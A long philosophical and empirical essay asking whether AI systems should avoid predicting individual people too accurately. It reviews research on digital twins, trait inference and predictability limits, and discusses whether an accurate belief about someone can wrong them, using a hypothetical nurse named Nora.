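# Should AI systems refrain from predicting individual people too accurately?

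## What it means to predict a particular person

A person-level prediction is a forecast of what one identified person will choose, say or do, as opposed to what people in general will do. Friends, doctors and employers have always made such forecasts. AI systems now make them too, using digital traces, the records people leave when they use a device or an online service, such as likes, searches, locations and messages. Much of the argument about these systems concerns what companies and states do with the results. A less familiar question is whether a very accurate forecast of one person can harm or wrong someone even if nobody acts on it, and so whether AI systems should refrain from making it.

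Suppose that Nora, a hospital nurse, has used the same AI assistant for six years, and that it has access to her messages, calendar and searches. In March, while sorting her mail, it computes a high probability that she will resign before the summer, though she has not yet decided anything. It saves the number in a file that nobody opens. Nora resigns in June, and neither she nor the hospital ever learns of the prediction.

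Parts of this story already exist. In *Before You Say It*, Samaradivakara, Danry and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,000 hours of everyday conversation from 14 people who wore a recording smartwatch, and used a language model to predict how each of them would respond next. The model predicted the intention behind a response, such as deflecting, disclosing or giving advice, rather than the exact words. One participant habitually held back ideas in front of a supervisor. When the supervisor asked whether they were missing anything, the model predicted that the participant would endorse the plan and add nothing. The participant's answer ended with "Looks good to me."

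### Groups, facts and silent forecasts

A model can forecast a group very well and its members badly. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of AI models on behavioural science tasks, expresses the difference as conditional probabilities. Predicting a population means estimating p(y | c), how often each behaviour y occurs in a situation c. Predicting one person means estimating p(y | x, c), where x is that person's characteristics. Centaur-70B, which its developers had tuned on psychology data, ranked 2nd of 20 models at matching the spread of human behaviour but 18th at the individual level. The individual ranking also counts a few tasks, such as economics problems, that involve no particular person.

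A model can predict a group's answers more accurately than another model does and still be right about fewer of its members. Suppose 70 of 100 people answer yes to a question. A model that predicts yes for 70 of them chosen at random, and no for the rest, matches the group's totals exactly but is right about only 58 individuals on average. A model that predicts yes for everyone is right about 70 individuals but overestimates the number of yes answers by 30.

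Inferring a present fact is also different from forecasting a future act. Nora's assistant might work out that she has already signed a contract with another hospital, or it might forecast that she will sign one. Nora could show that the assistant is wrong about an existing contract, but in March nobody can show that the forecast is wrong. In *The Prediction Society*, a law review article, Matsumi and Solove (2025) argue that the law should treat forecasts differently from other inferences, partly for this reason. They also point out that an intervention can prevent the event, which removes the only way to test the forecast, and that a forecast can cause the event it predicts. For example, a manager who expects Nora to leave might stop training her, and she then leaves. They also worry that forecasts built on past data entrench past inequality. These problems are serious, but most of them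 arise only if somebody acts on the forecast. If it stays in a closed file, the only remaining problem is that it is hard to refute, and Nora has no decision to contest.

Future acts are also harder to predict accurately. In 2021 Irina Raicu, in *Pride, Prejudice, and Predictions about People*, drew on teaching notes by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and sociologist Matthew Salganik to argue that individuals would remain hard to predict. Accidents, illnesses and love affairs disrupt lives, many thoughts leave no record, and people change. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but Nora's messages from March still contain no information about an accident in May. These obstacles matter more for predicting a resignation three months away than for predicting her next remark in a conversation.

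It also matters whether a system has actually made the forecast. An assistant with six years of Nora's messages may be able to predict her resignation without ever having done so. This ability is the model's latent capacity to predict her. A mere prediction is a forecast that a system makes or stores, but that no person or system acts on, publishes or tells to the person. If the assistant starts showing Nora job adverts because of a stored forecast, it has acted on that forecast, which is then no longer a mere prediction, even if no human has read it.

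### Accuracy and individual lift

Take again the 100 people of whom 70 say yes. Anyone who guesses yes every time is right 70% of the time without knowing anything about them individually. That 70% is the population baseline, the accuracy that comes from guessing what people in general, or people in the same demographic group, would do. Individual lift is the accuracy a system gains over this baseline by using data about the particular person. If a system reads each person's messages and gets 84 of the 100 right, its individual lift is 14 percentage points.

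That figure depends on the baseline. Suppose 40 of the 100 people are under thirty and only 16 of them say yes, while 54 of the 60 older people do. Guessing from age alone, with no for everyone under thirty and yes for the rest, gets 24 + 54 = 78 answers right. Against this baseline, the system that reads messages has a lift of only 6 points.

So we can't tell from raw accuracy whether a system has predicted someone too well. If 98 of 100 people answer yes to a question, a program that prints "yes" every time is 98% accurate and contains no information about anybody in particular. A system that is 84% accurate on the earlier question has used far more information specific to each person. The two kinds of prediction also invite different complaints. Someone whom a system judges by her age bracket can object that it stereotyped her, but Nora's complaint, if she has one, is that the assistant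 was right about her.

Social scientists who study prediction use a similar correction. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, used survey data on American children from birth to age nine to predict how they and their families would be doing when the children were fifteen. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a method that does no better than predicting the average for everyone, so it already includes one population baseline. They then subtracted the R² of a very simple model with a single input and called the difference "skill". The term comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters judge a complex model by how much it improves on a crude rule, such as assuming that tomorrow will be like today. For the median outcome, R² was 0.03 and skill was 0.01.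 Even a large skill could mislead. Their procedure seemed to predict a teenager's height very well, but two inputs, the child's sex and height percentile at nine, did almost as well.

To check more directly whether the forecasts depended on data about the particular speaker, Samaradivakara and colleagues replaced each participant's behavioural patterns with those of another participant chosen at random. They scored each forecast from 0 to 1 on how well it matched the speaker's real intention. The average score fell from 0.597 to 0.460, about the same as with no personal history. The advantage of using personal history therefore came from facts about that speaker, not from a better general theory of how people talk.

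Counting right answers can hide a system's ability to predict rare acts, though, such as Nora resigning. Suppose that 5 of the hospital's 100 nurses resign in a given year. Guessing that everyone will stay is right 95% of the time. If a system flags six nurses, including Nora, and three of them resign, it is wrong about the three who stayed and the two leavers it missed. It is also right 95% of the time, so its lift is zero. Yet a nurse on its list has a 50% chance of leaving, ten times the rate for the whole hospital. Scoring probabilities instead of yes-or-no guesses, as Cantrell and colleagues do, captures this difference. Giving every nurse a 5% chance of leaving produces a mean squared error of 0.0475, while giving the six flagged nurses 50% and the others about 2% reduces it to about 0.035. For rare acts, which are often the ones an employer or the police would most like to foresee,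 a claim that a system has no individual lift is weak unless it is based on a score of this kind.

### Harm, wrong and four claims

A harm is a setback to someone's interests, and a wrong is a breach of what others owe her. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described harm, in its usual legal sense, as the invasion of an interest. He noted that bad luck or an earthquake can defeat an interest, but only human beings can invade one. In that sense, a harm to Nora would have to come from the people who built the assistant, run it or hold the file.

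Harm and wrong often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A colleague who beats Nora to a promotion in a fair contest sets back her interests without wronging her. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey, 2017) discusses the philosopher Arthur Ripstein's example of a wrong without an obvious harm. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home without damaging the lock, naps in your bed in clean, lint-free pyjamas, and leaves everything clean. Most people think he has wronged you, although it is hard to name an interest he has set back. Healey presents such cases as a challenge to philosophers who explain wrongs in terms of interests.

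Prediction alone looks a little like the stranger's nap, since it too can leave no trace in the person's life. But the stranger entered a place that is clearly yours, while people disagree about whether the assistant enters anything of Nora's when it makes predictions from messages she let it read.

There are at least four claims that someone might make about Nora's case:

- The prediction wrongs her in itself, even if she never hears of it and nothing follows from it.
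- Prediction harms her through her belief that a system is predicting her, for instance because she starts to act differently.
- It harms her as power that somebody holds over her, even if they never use it.
- Only acting on the prediction harms her.

If only actions cause harm, then the claims about belief and about unused power are false. The prediction could still wrong Nora in itself, because a person can be wronged without being harmed. Someone could consistently hold that the number in the file does Nora no harm and that nobody should have computed it.

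In *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That’s bad news*, an essay for The Economist, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) comes close to saying that some forecasts are wrong in themselves. She asks whether there are "things we shouldn't predict, even if we could", and objects that forecasting people like the weather treats them as inert objects instead of agents who can defy the odds. *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, a summary of her book on prophecy, adds that accurate forecasts of people's fates bring us closer to "turning human beings into things". Her examples mostly support a weaker claim. Roman authorities banned prophecies of the emperor's death because they tended to get emperors killed, and a forecast of poverty harms someone when a lender hears it and refuses credit. In both cases, the harm depends on someone learning of the prediction. Véliz also holds that when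 forecasts of people become more accurate, it is because the forecasters are determining what people do. This may well be true of a lender, but it doesn't fit the smartwatch study, where the researchers tested their forecasts against recorded conversations and the forecasts could not influence what anyone said.

Experiments support the claim about belief. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports that the presence of a supposed AI predictor could lead people to give up a guaranteed reward, although the systems in the experiments didn't predict anything. If Nora loses out in this way, her belief is enough to cause the loss, whether or not a real forecast about her exists.

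The claim about unused power depends on who could open the file. If Nora's employer, the hospital, knew in March what she would do in June, it could plan and act before she had made her own plans. Newcomb's problem isolates this advantage in a puzzle where a predictor fixes the stakes before a person chooses.

### What refraining could mean

An AI system could refrain from predicting Nora by never learning to predict her, by not giving predictions, or by giving only predictions of limited accuracy.

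Not learning to predict individuals is the most thorough option, but some developers are training models to do exactly that. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained both to predict individual behaviour and to match the statistics of whole populations. A developer could drop the individual half of that training and keep the rest, but this probably wouldn't be enough. When Huang and colleagues had models fill in one missing survey answer from a person's other answers, the most accurate was Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, rather than any of the models tuned on behavioural data. The smartwatch researchers didn't train a model at all, but gave an ordinary one a record of each person's habits. So to lose the latent capacity to predict Nora, an assistant might have to go without her history as well as the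 training.

An AI system can also refrain by not issuing predictions, as when the assistant declines to tell the hospital whether Nora is about to leave. Her boss learns nothing, but the assistant could still make the prediction, and whoever controls it could change the rule. Withholding predictions therefore does little to address the worry about unused power. If the assistant still runs the calculation, withholding the result does nothing to address the objection that the calculation itself wrongs her.

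Limiting accuracy would mean capping individual lift, which is how much a prediction about one person improves on the average for her group. Asked whether Nora will leave her job, the assistant would reply that about 5 in 100 nurses at her hospital leave in a year, which applies equally to everyone else on the ward. Nora might want an exception for predictions given to her, since a warning in March that she was likely to leave could have been useful. If only acting on predictions does harm, the model needs no cap, and the rules should restrict how the hospital uses its predictions.

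## How accurately particular people can be predicted today

How much a cap on individual lift would matter depends on how much lift systems now achieve. Published figures differ enormously. One famous estimate puts the predictability of people's movements at 93%, while models that predict how a child's life will go typically explain a few per cent of the variation. Much of this difference comes from what researchers chose to predict and what they compared the result with, and less from how good the models were.

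### Likes, locations and posts

Early work used records that social networks and phone companies already held. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) reduced the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 users to a smaller set of dimensions and fitted ordinary regression models to them. The models correctly distinguished gay men from straight men in 88% of cases, African Americans from white Americans in 95%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%.

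These percentages are easy to misread because they describe a test on pairs. Given one gay man and one straight man chosen at random, the model gave the gay man the higher score 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Picking individuals out of a whole population is harder. Suppose 50 men in 1,000 are gay and the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that includes 25 of the 50 gay men would also include about 46 straight men, so nearly two thirds of the men selected would be straight.

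Personality was harder to predict. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 between predicted and measured scores in the Facebook study for the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so 0.40 corresponds to 16%. For openness, Kosinski and colleagues came close to the test-retest accuracy of a standard personality test, so part of the shortfall came from the tests themselves. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a later meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues that found similar correlations, from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

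Few of these figures show how much more accurate a model is than a prediction from a person's age and sex alone. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar comparison, using a range of demographic facts. Among 2,623 Americans, likes and status updates predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43. Adding them to the demographic facts explained a further 6 to 16% of the variation in income, a real but modest gain.

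Those studies inferred present facts. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, looked at future behaviour, and asked how well any method, however clever, could predict where someone will be next. According to Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010), they had three months of anonymous phone records for 50,000 people, chosen at random from 10 million. For each person they estimated the entropy of the sequence of locations, which is the average uncertainty about the next location given all the earlier ones. Entropy comes in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If someone visits N places and has an entropy of S, the highest possible accuracy Π satisfies

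S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

The equation comes from Fano's inequality, a result in information theory. The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the prediction will be right, and the last is the uncertainty about where the person is if it is wrong. For someone with 50 regular places, an entropy of about 0.76 bits gives Π = 0.93, the upper limit Song and colleagues found across their users. This limit hardly depends on how far people travel. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes it as staying near 93% even for people who range over more than 10 kilometres.

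This figure is an upper limit on accuracy, which no actual model had reached, and later researchers lowered it. Someone who is at home at 2 a.m. is probably still at home at 3 a.m., so a program that always predicts "no change" is often counted as correct. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) argues that the high figure mostly reflects people staying put, and puts the limit for movement itself at about 71%. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) describes a revision by Smith and colleagues, who considered only places that a person could physically reach in time and got a limit of 81 to 85%. It also mentions that the limit for movements in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake was still 85%, so routines can survive a disaster. Even predictions based on routine require data about the individual, since nobody could guess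 Nora's address from data about the average nurse, but they require very little insight into her.

*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) applied the same mathematics to words. The study used 30.9 million posts from 13,905 Twitter users, covering 927 people and the 15 contacts each of them mentioned most often. From a person's own earlier posts, an ideal method could guess the next word about 53% of the time, even though the typical user had a vocabulary of some 5,000 words. The posts of eight or nine contacts were just as informative as the person's own. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of contacts, Bagrow and colleagues estimated that accuracy could reach at most 61% from contacts' posts alone and 64% with the person's own posts added. So if someone deletes her account, the platform may still be able to predict her words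 with about 95% of the accuracy it could have achieved had she stayed.

Strangers' posts were also quite informative. When the researchers swapped each person's contacts for other people's, or substituted random posts from the same times, the ceiling on guessing the next word of a post still approached 51%, because so much of any post follows from ordinary English and the day's news. Real contacts therefore add about 10 percentage points. Since the ceiling only concerns guessing the next word, we can learn little from it about whether Nora's friends reveal her plans to resign.

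### What language models infer from writing

Language models can infer a writer's traits directly from prose. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, published in 2025, used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education. The predictions were nearly as accurate as, or more accurate than, those from genetic data and expert assessments, and the findings held up among the 1,618 people with complete records. This is a favourable case for prediction, because an essay is a sample of the writer's cognitive ability.

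Predicting personality from casual writing is harder. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral a Facebook user's posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that user. They compared the results with the same models' answers without the posts, and with values based on how people in general score. The posts did not consistently improve accuracy, and neither did longer extracts. The models were most accurate for people with middling scores, and often kept their answers near the middle for people with very high or low scores.

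These models are old, and nobody had trained them on thousands of other users with known scores, as Kosinski and colleagues trained theirs. The kind of text may also matter. Personal history did help in the smartwatch study, where the model had a record of how each person had responded in similar situations and had to predict another such response. A Facebook post about a holiday is much weaker evidence of whether its writer "tends to be disorganised".

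### Digital twins

A digital twin here is a language model given one real person's data and asked to answer as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known twins. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants then answered surveys and played economic games for real money, and repeated both two weeks later. The researchers put each person's interview transcript, survey answers or both into a model's prompt and told it to imitate that person on questions whose answers it had not seen. They also removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. The paper's first version dates from 2024, but the current one uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model.

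On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, the share of answers that matched the person's own was:

| Method | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
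| Qwen3.5-27B with interview and survey answers, after training on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row shows test-retest consistency, which researchers use as a practical ceiling. People often quote the results as a percentage of that ceiling. The 2024 version gave 85%. The current figures give 87% for the interview alone and 92% for the interview and survey together, but the set of questions may also have changed between versions, so the rise doesn't measure progress in the models very well.

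The ratio in any case makes the twins look better than they are at predicting individuals, because giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on it. A more informative measure is how much of the distance between that baseline and the ceiling a twin covers. Given the interview and survey, Claude Opus 5.5 covers 13.5 of the 20.2 points, or two thirds, and the specially trained Qwen model covers nearly four fifths. By this measure too, the twins' predictions capture a good deal about the particular person. Twins given only demographic facts cover about a twentieth of the distance.

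Some of this is simple retrieval. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions, and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

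But the interview and survey data did not improve predictions when people had money at stake. In the games, which included dividing a sum with a stranger and deciding whether to cooperate, the researchers measured the average gap between predicted and actual choices on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.29 for the twin with interview and survey data, 0.27 for the demographic twin, and 0.28 for a guess of the sample average. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The twins' choices were also closer to the earnings-maximising choice than people's were. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview captures the values people express but not how they act on them under particular incentives, in which case two more hours of interviewing might not help much.

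*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) instead used questionnaires, asking 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and decisions, and later repeating 88 of them. GPT-4.1-mini was given each person's other answers and predicted these 88 with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the 81.7% accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers.

The study's accuracy measure gives a lot of credit for near misses. On a numerical scale, a prediction scores 1 minus its error divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83%. Random answers score 59%. The study also didn't compare the twins with predictions from demographics alone, so its 88% accuracy doesn't show how much the twins had learned about anyone in particular.

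### The Columbia mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a team based mainly at Columbia University, filled that gap. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on matters such as hiring algorithms, online misinformation and luxury goods, and 1,784 of them took part. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions on their behalf with different amounts of information:

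| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model more than 500 of a person's answers made its predictions 0.2 percentage points more accurate than giving it 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance, and 1.4 points more accurate than giving it no personal data. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the model with no personal data than to those of the person it was supposed to imitate.

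The correlation of 0.197 is far below the 0.86 that Park and colleagues' twins with interviews and surveys reached for personality. Much of the difference comes from what each team correlated. Park and colleagues calculated correlations across questions or traits for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each outcome.

Suppose Nora and two colleagues rate three statements from 1 to 7, and a model with no information about them predicts the average answer every time.

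| | "I pay my bills on time" | "I enjoy parties" | "I would eat insects" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Cara | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Model's prediction for each of them | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Across the three statements, the model's predictions correlate at 0.94 with Nora's answers, 0.94 with Ben's and 1 with Cara's. Its accuracy, by Toubia and colleagues' method, is 89%. But the predictions reflect only that people in general pay their bills and would rather not eat insects. The model gives all three people the same number for any one statement, so its predictions don't show that Ben enjoys parties more than Nora does.

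Something similar happens with real personality scores. In the sample that Toubia and colleagues recruited, the average was 4.0 out of 5 for agreeableness but 2.7 for neuroticism, and a model can get that pattern right for most people without any information about them individually. In Park and colleagues' study, the demographic twins' predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with people's trait scores, yet their average error was 0.65 points on the five-point scale, the same as from predicting the sample average for everybody. The twins with interviews and surveys cut the error to 0.47, so those sources did add information about individuals, but a good part of the 0.86 correlation didn't depend on it.

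A correlation across people can also rise while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A demographic model predicts 3 for both and is off by one point each time. A twin with full data predicts 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still off by one point each time.

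The right measure depends on what the prediction is for. A hospital that wants to know which nurses are most likely to leave needs to rank them correctly, while someone who claims to have a faithful copy of Nora has to predict her actual answers. The twins did both poorly on the mega-study's tasks, since a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people.

### The twin studies of 2026

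Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro. Although models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, the best results overall came from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its output turned off, which raised the correlation only to 0.232.

Several teams have since reused the Twin-2K-500 data. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested DeepSeek V3, V3.1 and V4-Flash, Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 2.5 Max. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, compared with the 71.7% that GPT-4.1-mini had achieved. Correlations between predicted and actual answers were medium to large across one person's answers, but across people they were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks no better than random. A model can evidently get better at reproducing general psychological effects without predicting individuals more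 accurately. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 well-known effects, against five to seven for the other models, but the older DeepSeek V3 was still slightly more accurate about individuals.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, isolated individual differences more strictly. They used GPT-4.1-mini's existing predictions for 12 experiments in which different people had seen different versions of a question. They subtracted the average for each version from every answer, human or predicted, and correlated what remained. The median correlation was 0.028. In one experiment, people chose differently when the same outcomes were presented as losses instead of gains. The digital twins showed this effect somewhat more strongly, but the correlation between individual people and their twins was 0.003. In a separate test, on how Democrats and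 Republicans see each other, the models included GPT-5.4, Qwen3.8 and Llama 4 Scout. Newer models performed better in some respects but didn't reliably reduce the amount of human data a study would need.

Shopping decisions have been a little easier to predict. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) predicted whether 30 people would buy each of 20 products at a given price. With a person's full survey history, the small model gpt-5.4-nano was right 57% of the time in one round of the survey and 56% in another. The researchers then used a system to search for the facts that mattered, using other people and other products. It selected restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, both inferred from seven survey questions. Replacing the full history with this short profile raised accuracy to between 62% and 63%. The larger gpt-5.4,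 with the full history, did not reliably beat gpt-5.4-nano. People's own two answers agreed 85% of the time, so most of the gap between the model's accuracy and people's own consistency remains. In a companion study of 100 people, *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) sorted each history into background, decision style and preferences, which improved accuracy by only 1.2 to 1.3 points on gpt-5.4-nano and gpt-5.4-mini.

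*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) is the exception among these studies, and it used different data. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a German household survey that has run for 41 years, then predicted their answers to 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, with Gemma 4, and the best correlation was 0.590, with Qwen 3. This correlation is calculated across people, so it is the same kind of measure as the mega-study's 0.197, and it is three times as large. Both models' weights can be downloaded openly, and the survey data was not collected for building twins.

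I think the accuracy of digital twins depends more on the choice of questions than on the choice of model. Questions in a household survey or the General Social Survey are about settled attitudes and circumstances, and a long file about someone is likely to contain something closely related to the next question. In the mega-study, participants had to react to unfamiliar material. The strongest evidence is that Claude Opus 5.5, with the same people and the same transcripts, showed a large lift on survey questions and none in the economic games. Changing the model within the mega-study made little difference. Still, none of the models that Peng and colleagues tested is as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, so a rerun with newer models could narrow the gap.

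### Why accuracy stops where it does

Predictions are wrong partly because people answer inconsistently. In the studies above, people repeated their earlier answers with an accuracy of about 80 to 85%. No model can predict a slip of the finger or a passing mood from data collected weeks before.

A model could exceed 80% accuracy, though, because test-retest consistency is not a strict limit. Suppose that Nora would say yes to a certain question nine times out of ten. If someone asks her twice, her answers match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that always predicts yes for her is right 90% of the time. A single earlier answer is a noisy guide to what someone usually thinks, so a system that has watched Nora for years could in principle predict her next answer better than her last answer does. None of the twins described here outperforms people's own earlier answers on average.

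Missing information is a bigger obstacle to predicting what happens in people's lives than to predicting their answers to questions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams used survey data from earlier in children's lives to predict six outcomes for American fifteen-year-olds and their families. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the frequencies of three of these outcomes in the training data: 21% for a layoff, 23% for job training and 6% for eviction. Some teams built their models on social theory and others started from large numbers of variables, but even the best entries were inaccurate and barely beat a simple benchmark. The later study by Cantrell and colleagues found similar results for hundreds of other outcomes in the same survey.

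To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families in depth for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. Interviews can reveal things a survey never asked about. A questionnaire might record that a mother has a job but not that an aunt pays the rent when the mother is out of work, and a better algorithm couldn't recover that missing information.

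More questions would help with that, but they also make it harder for a model to learn which answers matter. If 6% of 2,000 families are evicted, the model has only 120 evictions to learn from, and with thousands of variables, many will correlate with eviction by chance. Language models partly avoid this problem because they have already learned general patterns in people's lives. That may be why Claude Opus 5.5, without any training on the other participants, matched a conventional statistical model trained on their answers to the same questions (72.8% against 72.6%).

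And some of the events that decide an outcome haven't happened yet. Suppose Nora will resign if her mother falls ill this spring and will otherwise stay, and the chance of illness is 30%. A forecaster with every relevant fact in March should put the chance that she resigns at 30%. If it has to give a yes-or-no answer, it should say that she will stay, and it will be wrong in three such cases out of ten. Such events are one reason predicting a fifteen-year-old's life from data up to age nine is so much less accurate than predicting a survey answer two weeks ahead.

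### What a system could predict about Nora

From six years of Nora's messages, calendar entries and searches, her assistant could probably predict where she will be on an ordinary Tuesday and how she would answer most questions about politics, religion or her family. It could often guess whether she will disclose something or deflect when talking to someone she knows. If she has already signed a contract with another hospital, the assistant may not need to predict that, because it could find the email.

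There is much less evidence that it could predict how generous she will be with real money, what she will think of something unlike anything in her records, or what her life will look like in six years. Predicting a resignation three months ahead is somewhere in between, since she may have left plenty of relevant evidence but hasn't decided whether to leave. A forecast that she is several times as likely to leave as the average nurse is believable, but a near-certain forecast in March would be believable only if she had more or less made up her mind without noticing.

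How accurately someone can be predicted also depends on who they are. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Park and colleagues, using richer data and a newer model, found that the accuracy gaps between education and income groups were no larger than the gaps in how consistent those groups' own answers were. But Di Cursi and colleagues' models were often wrong about people at the extremes of a trait, so an unusual person may be harder to predict than the averages suggest.

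All of this evidence comes from people who volunteered a few hours of interviews and questionnaires, or from a single kind of data. The smartwatch study recorded far more of each person's life, but it was very small. Nobody has published a test of a current model on years of one person's messages, searches and calendar together, which an assistant like Nora's would have. Those records show what she did as well as what she says about herself, and the interview-based twins were worst at predicting behaviour. I therefore expect the published figures to understate how well her assistant could predict her, though perhaps not by much for events that depend on luck.

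## Can an accurate belief about someone wrong them?

A man who has struggled with alcohol for years has been sober for eight months. At a university reception he drinks nothing, but a visiting speaker spills wine on his sleeve. At home his wife smells the wine, and he can see in her eyes that she thinks he is drinking again. She has good evidence and says nothing, yet he may feel she owes him an apology. The philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, who introduced the case in 2019, call this doxastic wronging, which means wronging someone simply by what one believes about them.

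Quanbeck's *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry* recounts the main reason given for thinking that the belief itself wrongs the husband. If his wife apologised for not asking more questions first, or for the look in her eyes, but still believed that he had been drinking, her apology would feel insincere.

If they are right, a forecast in a closed file might wrong Nora too. The argument needs three premises:

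- A belief can wrong the person it is about, even if the believer never acts on it.
- An AI system's prediction is a belief, or is enough like one.
- A belief can wrong someone even if it is accurate and the evidence for it is good.

The case of the wine stain supports only the first of these. The believer is human, and her belief is false.

A different example tests all three. Nora asks her friend Maya to lend her $2,000 and promises to repay it by December. Maya asks her AI assistant whether Nora will repay. The assistant has years of their messages and a record of Nora's past debts, and it estimates a 92% chance that she won't. The estimate is reliable, since about 92 in 100 people for whom the assistant makes this estimate fail to repay. Maya lends the money anyway and never mentions the forecast.

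### Must the belief be false?

Schroeder (2018) argues in *When Beliefs Wrong* that beliefs wrong people only when they falsely diminish them. To diminish someone is to see what she contributes as worse than it is, or as less her own doing. A jealous wife who wrongly suspects her husband of being interested in other women sees what he contributes as worse than it is. Someone who assumes that an Asian neighbour must be good at maths may see the neighbour's ability as less her own doing, although the belief is flattering. The belief that Nora will break her promise diminishes her if it is false.

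Falsehood matters to Schroeder because he thinks the moral reasons against a belief come from the harm of being mistaken. Someone with a peanut allergy should be slow to believe that a sandwich contains almond butter, but the belief does no harm if it is true. Similarly, a marriage suffers when one partner falsely suspects the other, even if the suspicion is well hidden.

On this view, if Maya and 99 lenders like her all conclude that their friends won't repay, about eight of the 100 would wrong their friends. A more accurate model would reduce that number, which is the opposite of what someone who wants to cap the accuracy of predictions would expect.

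Schroeder's view still allows criticism of some true beliefs. If Gretchen knows that Alex is hiding behind one of three doors and fires through one of them, she acts wrongly given what she knows, even if she picks the wrong door and he is unhurt. Likewise, a manager who decides on thin evidence that a young married woman wants a job for its maternity benefits may be right, but he shouldn't have believed it. Because a mistake would wrong her, he needs more evidence than he would for a harmless belief. This requirement rules out lucky guesses but not well-supported forecasts. If Maya needs to be 95% sure before concluding that a friend will let her down, 92% isn't enough, but a better model might give her 99%.

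Forecasts raise a difficulty for Schroeder that beliefs about the past don't. Crawford points out in *Wronging in Believing* that a belief about what someone will do may not yet be true or false, because that depends on what they end up doing. A wife who is convinced that her husband will eventually drink again weakens the trust between them now, whether or not he does. Similarly, it would be odd if Maya had to wait until December to find out whether she had wronged Nora in October. Schroeder could reply that statements about the future are already true or false and we just don't know which. But the damage to the friendship in October would be the same whether Maya's belief was true or false, so he would still have to explain why only a false belief would wrong Nora.

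### Taking someone's word

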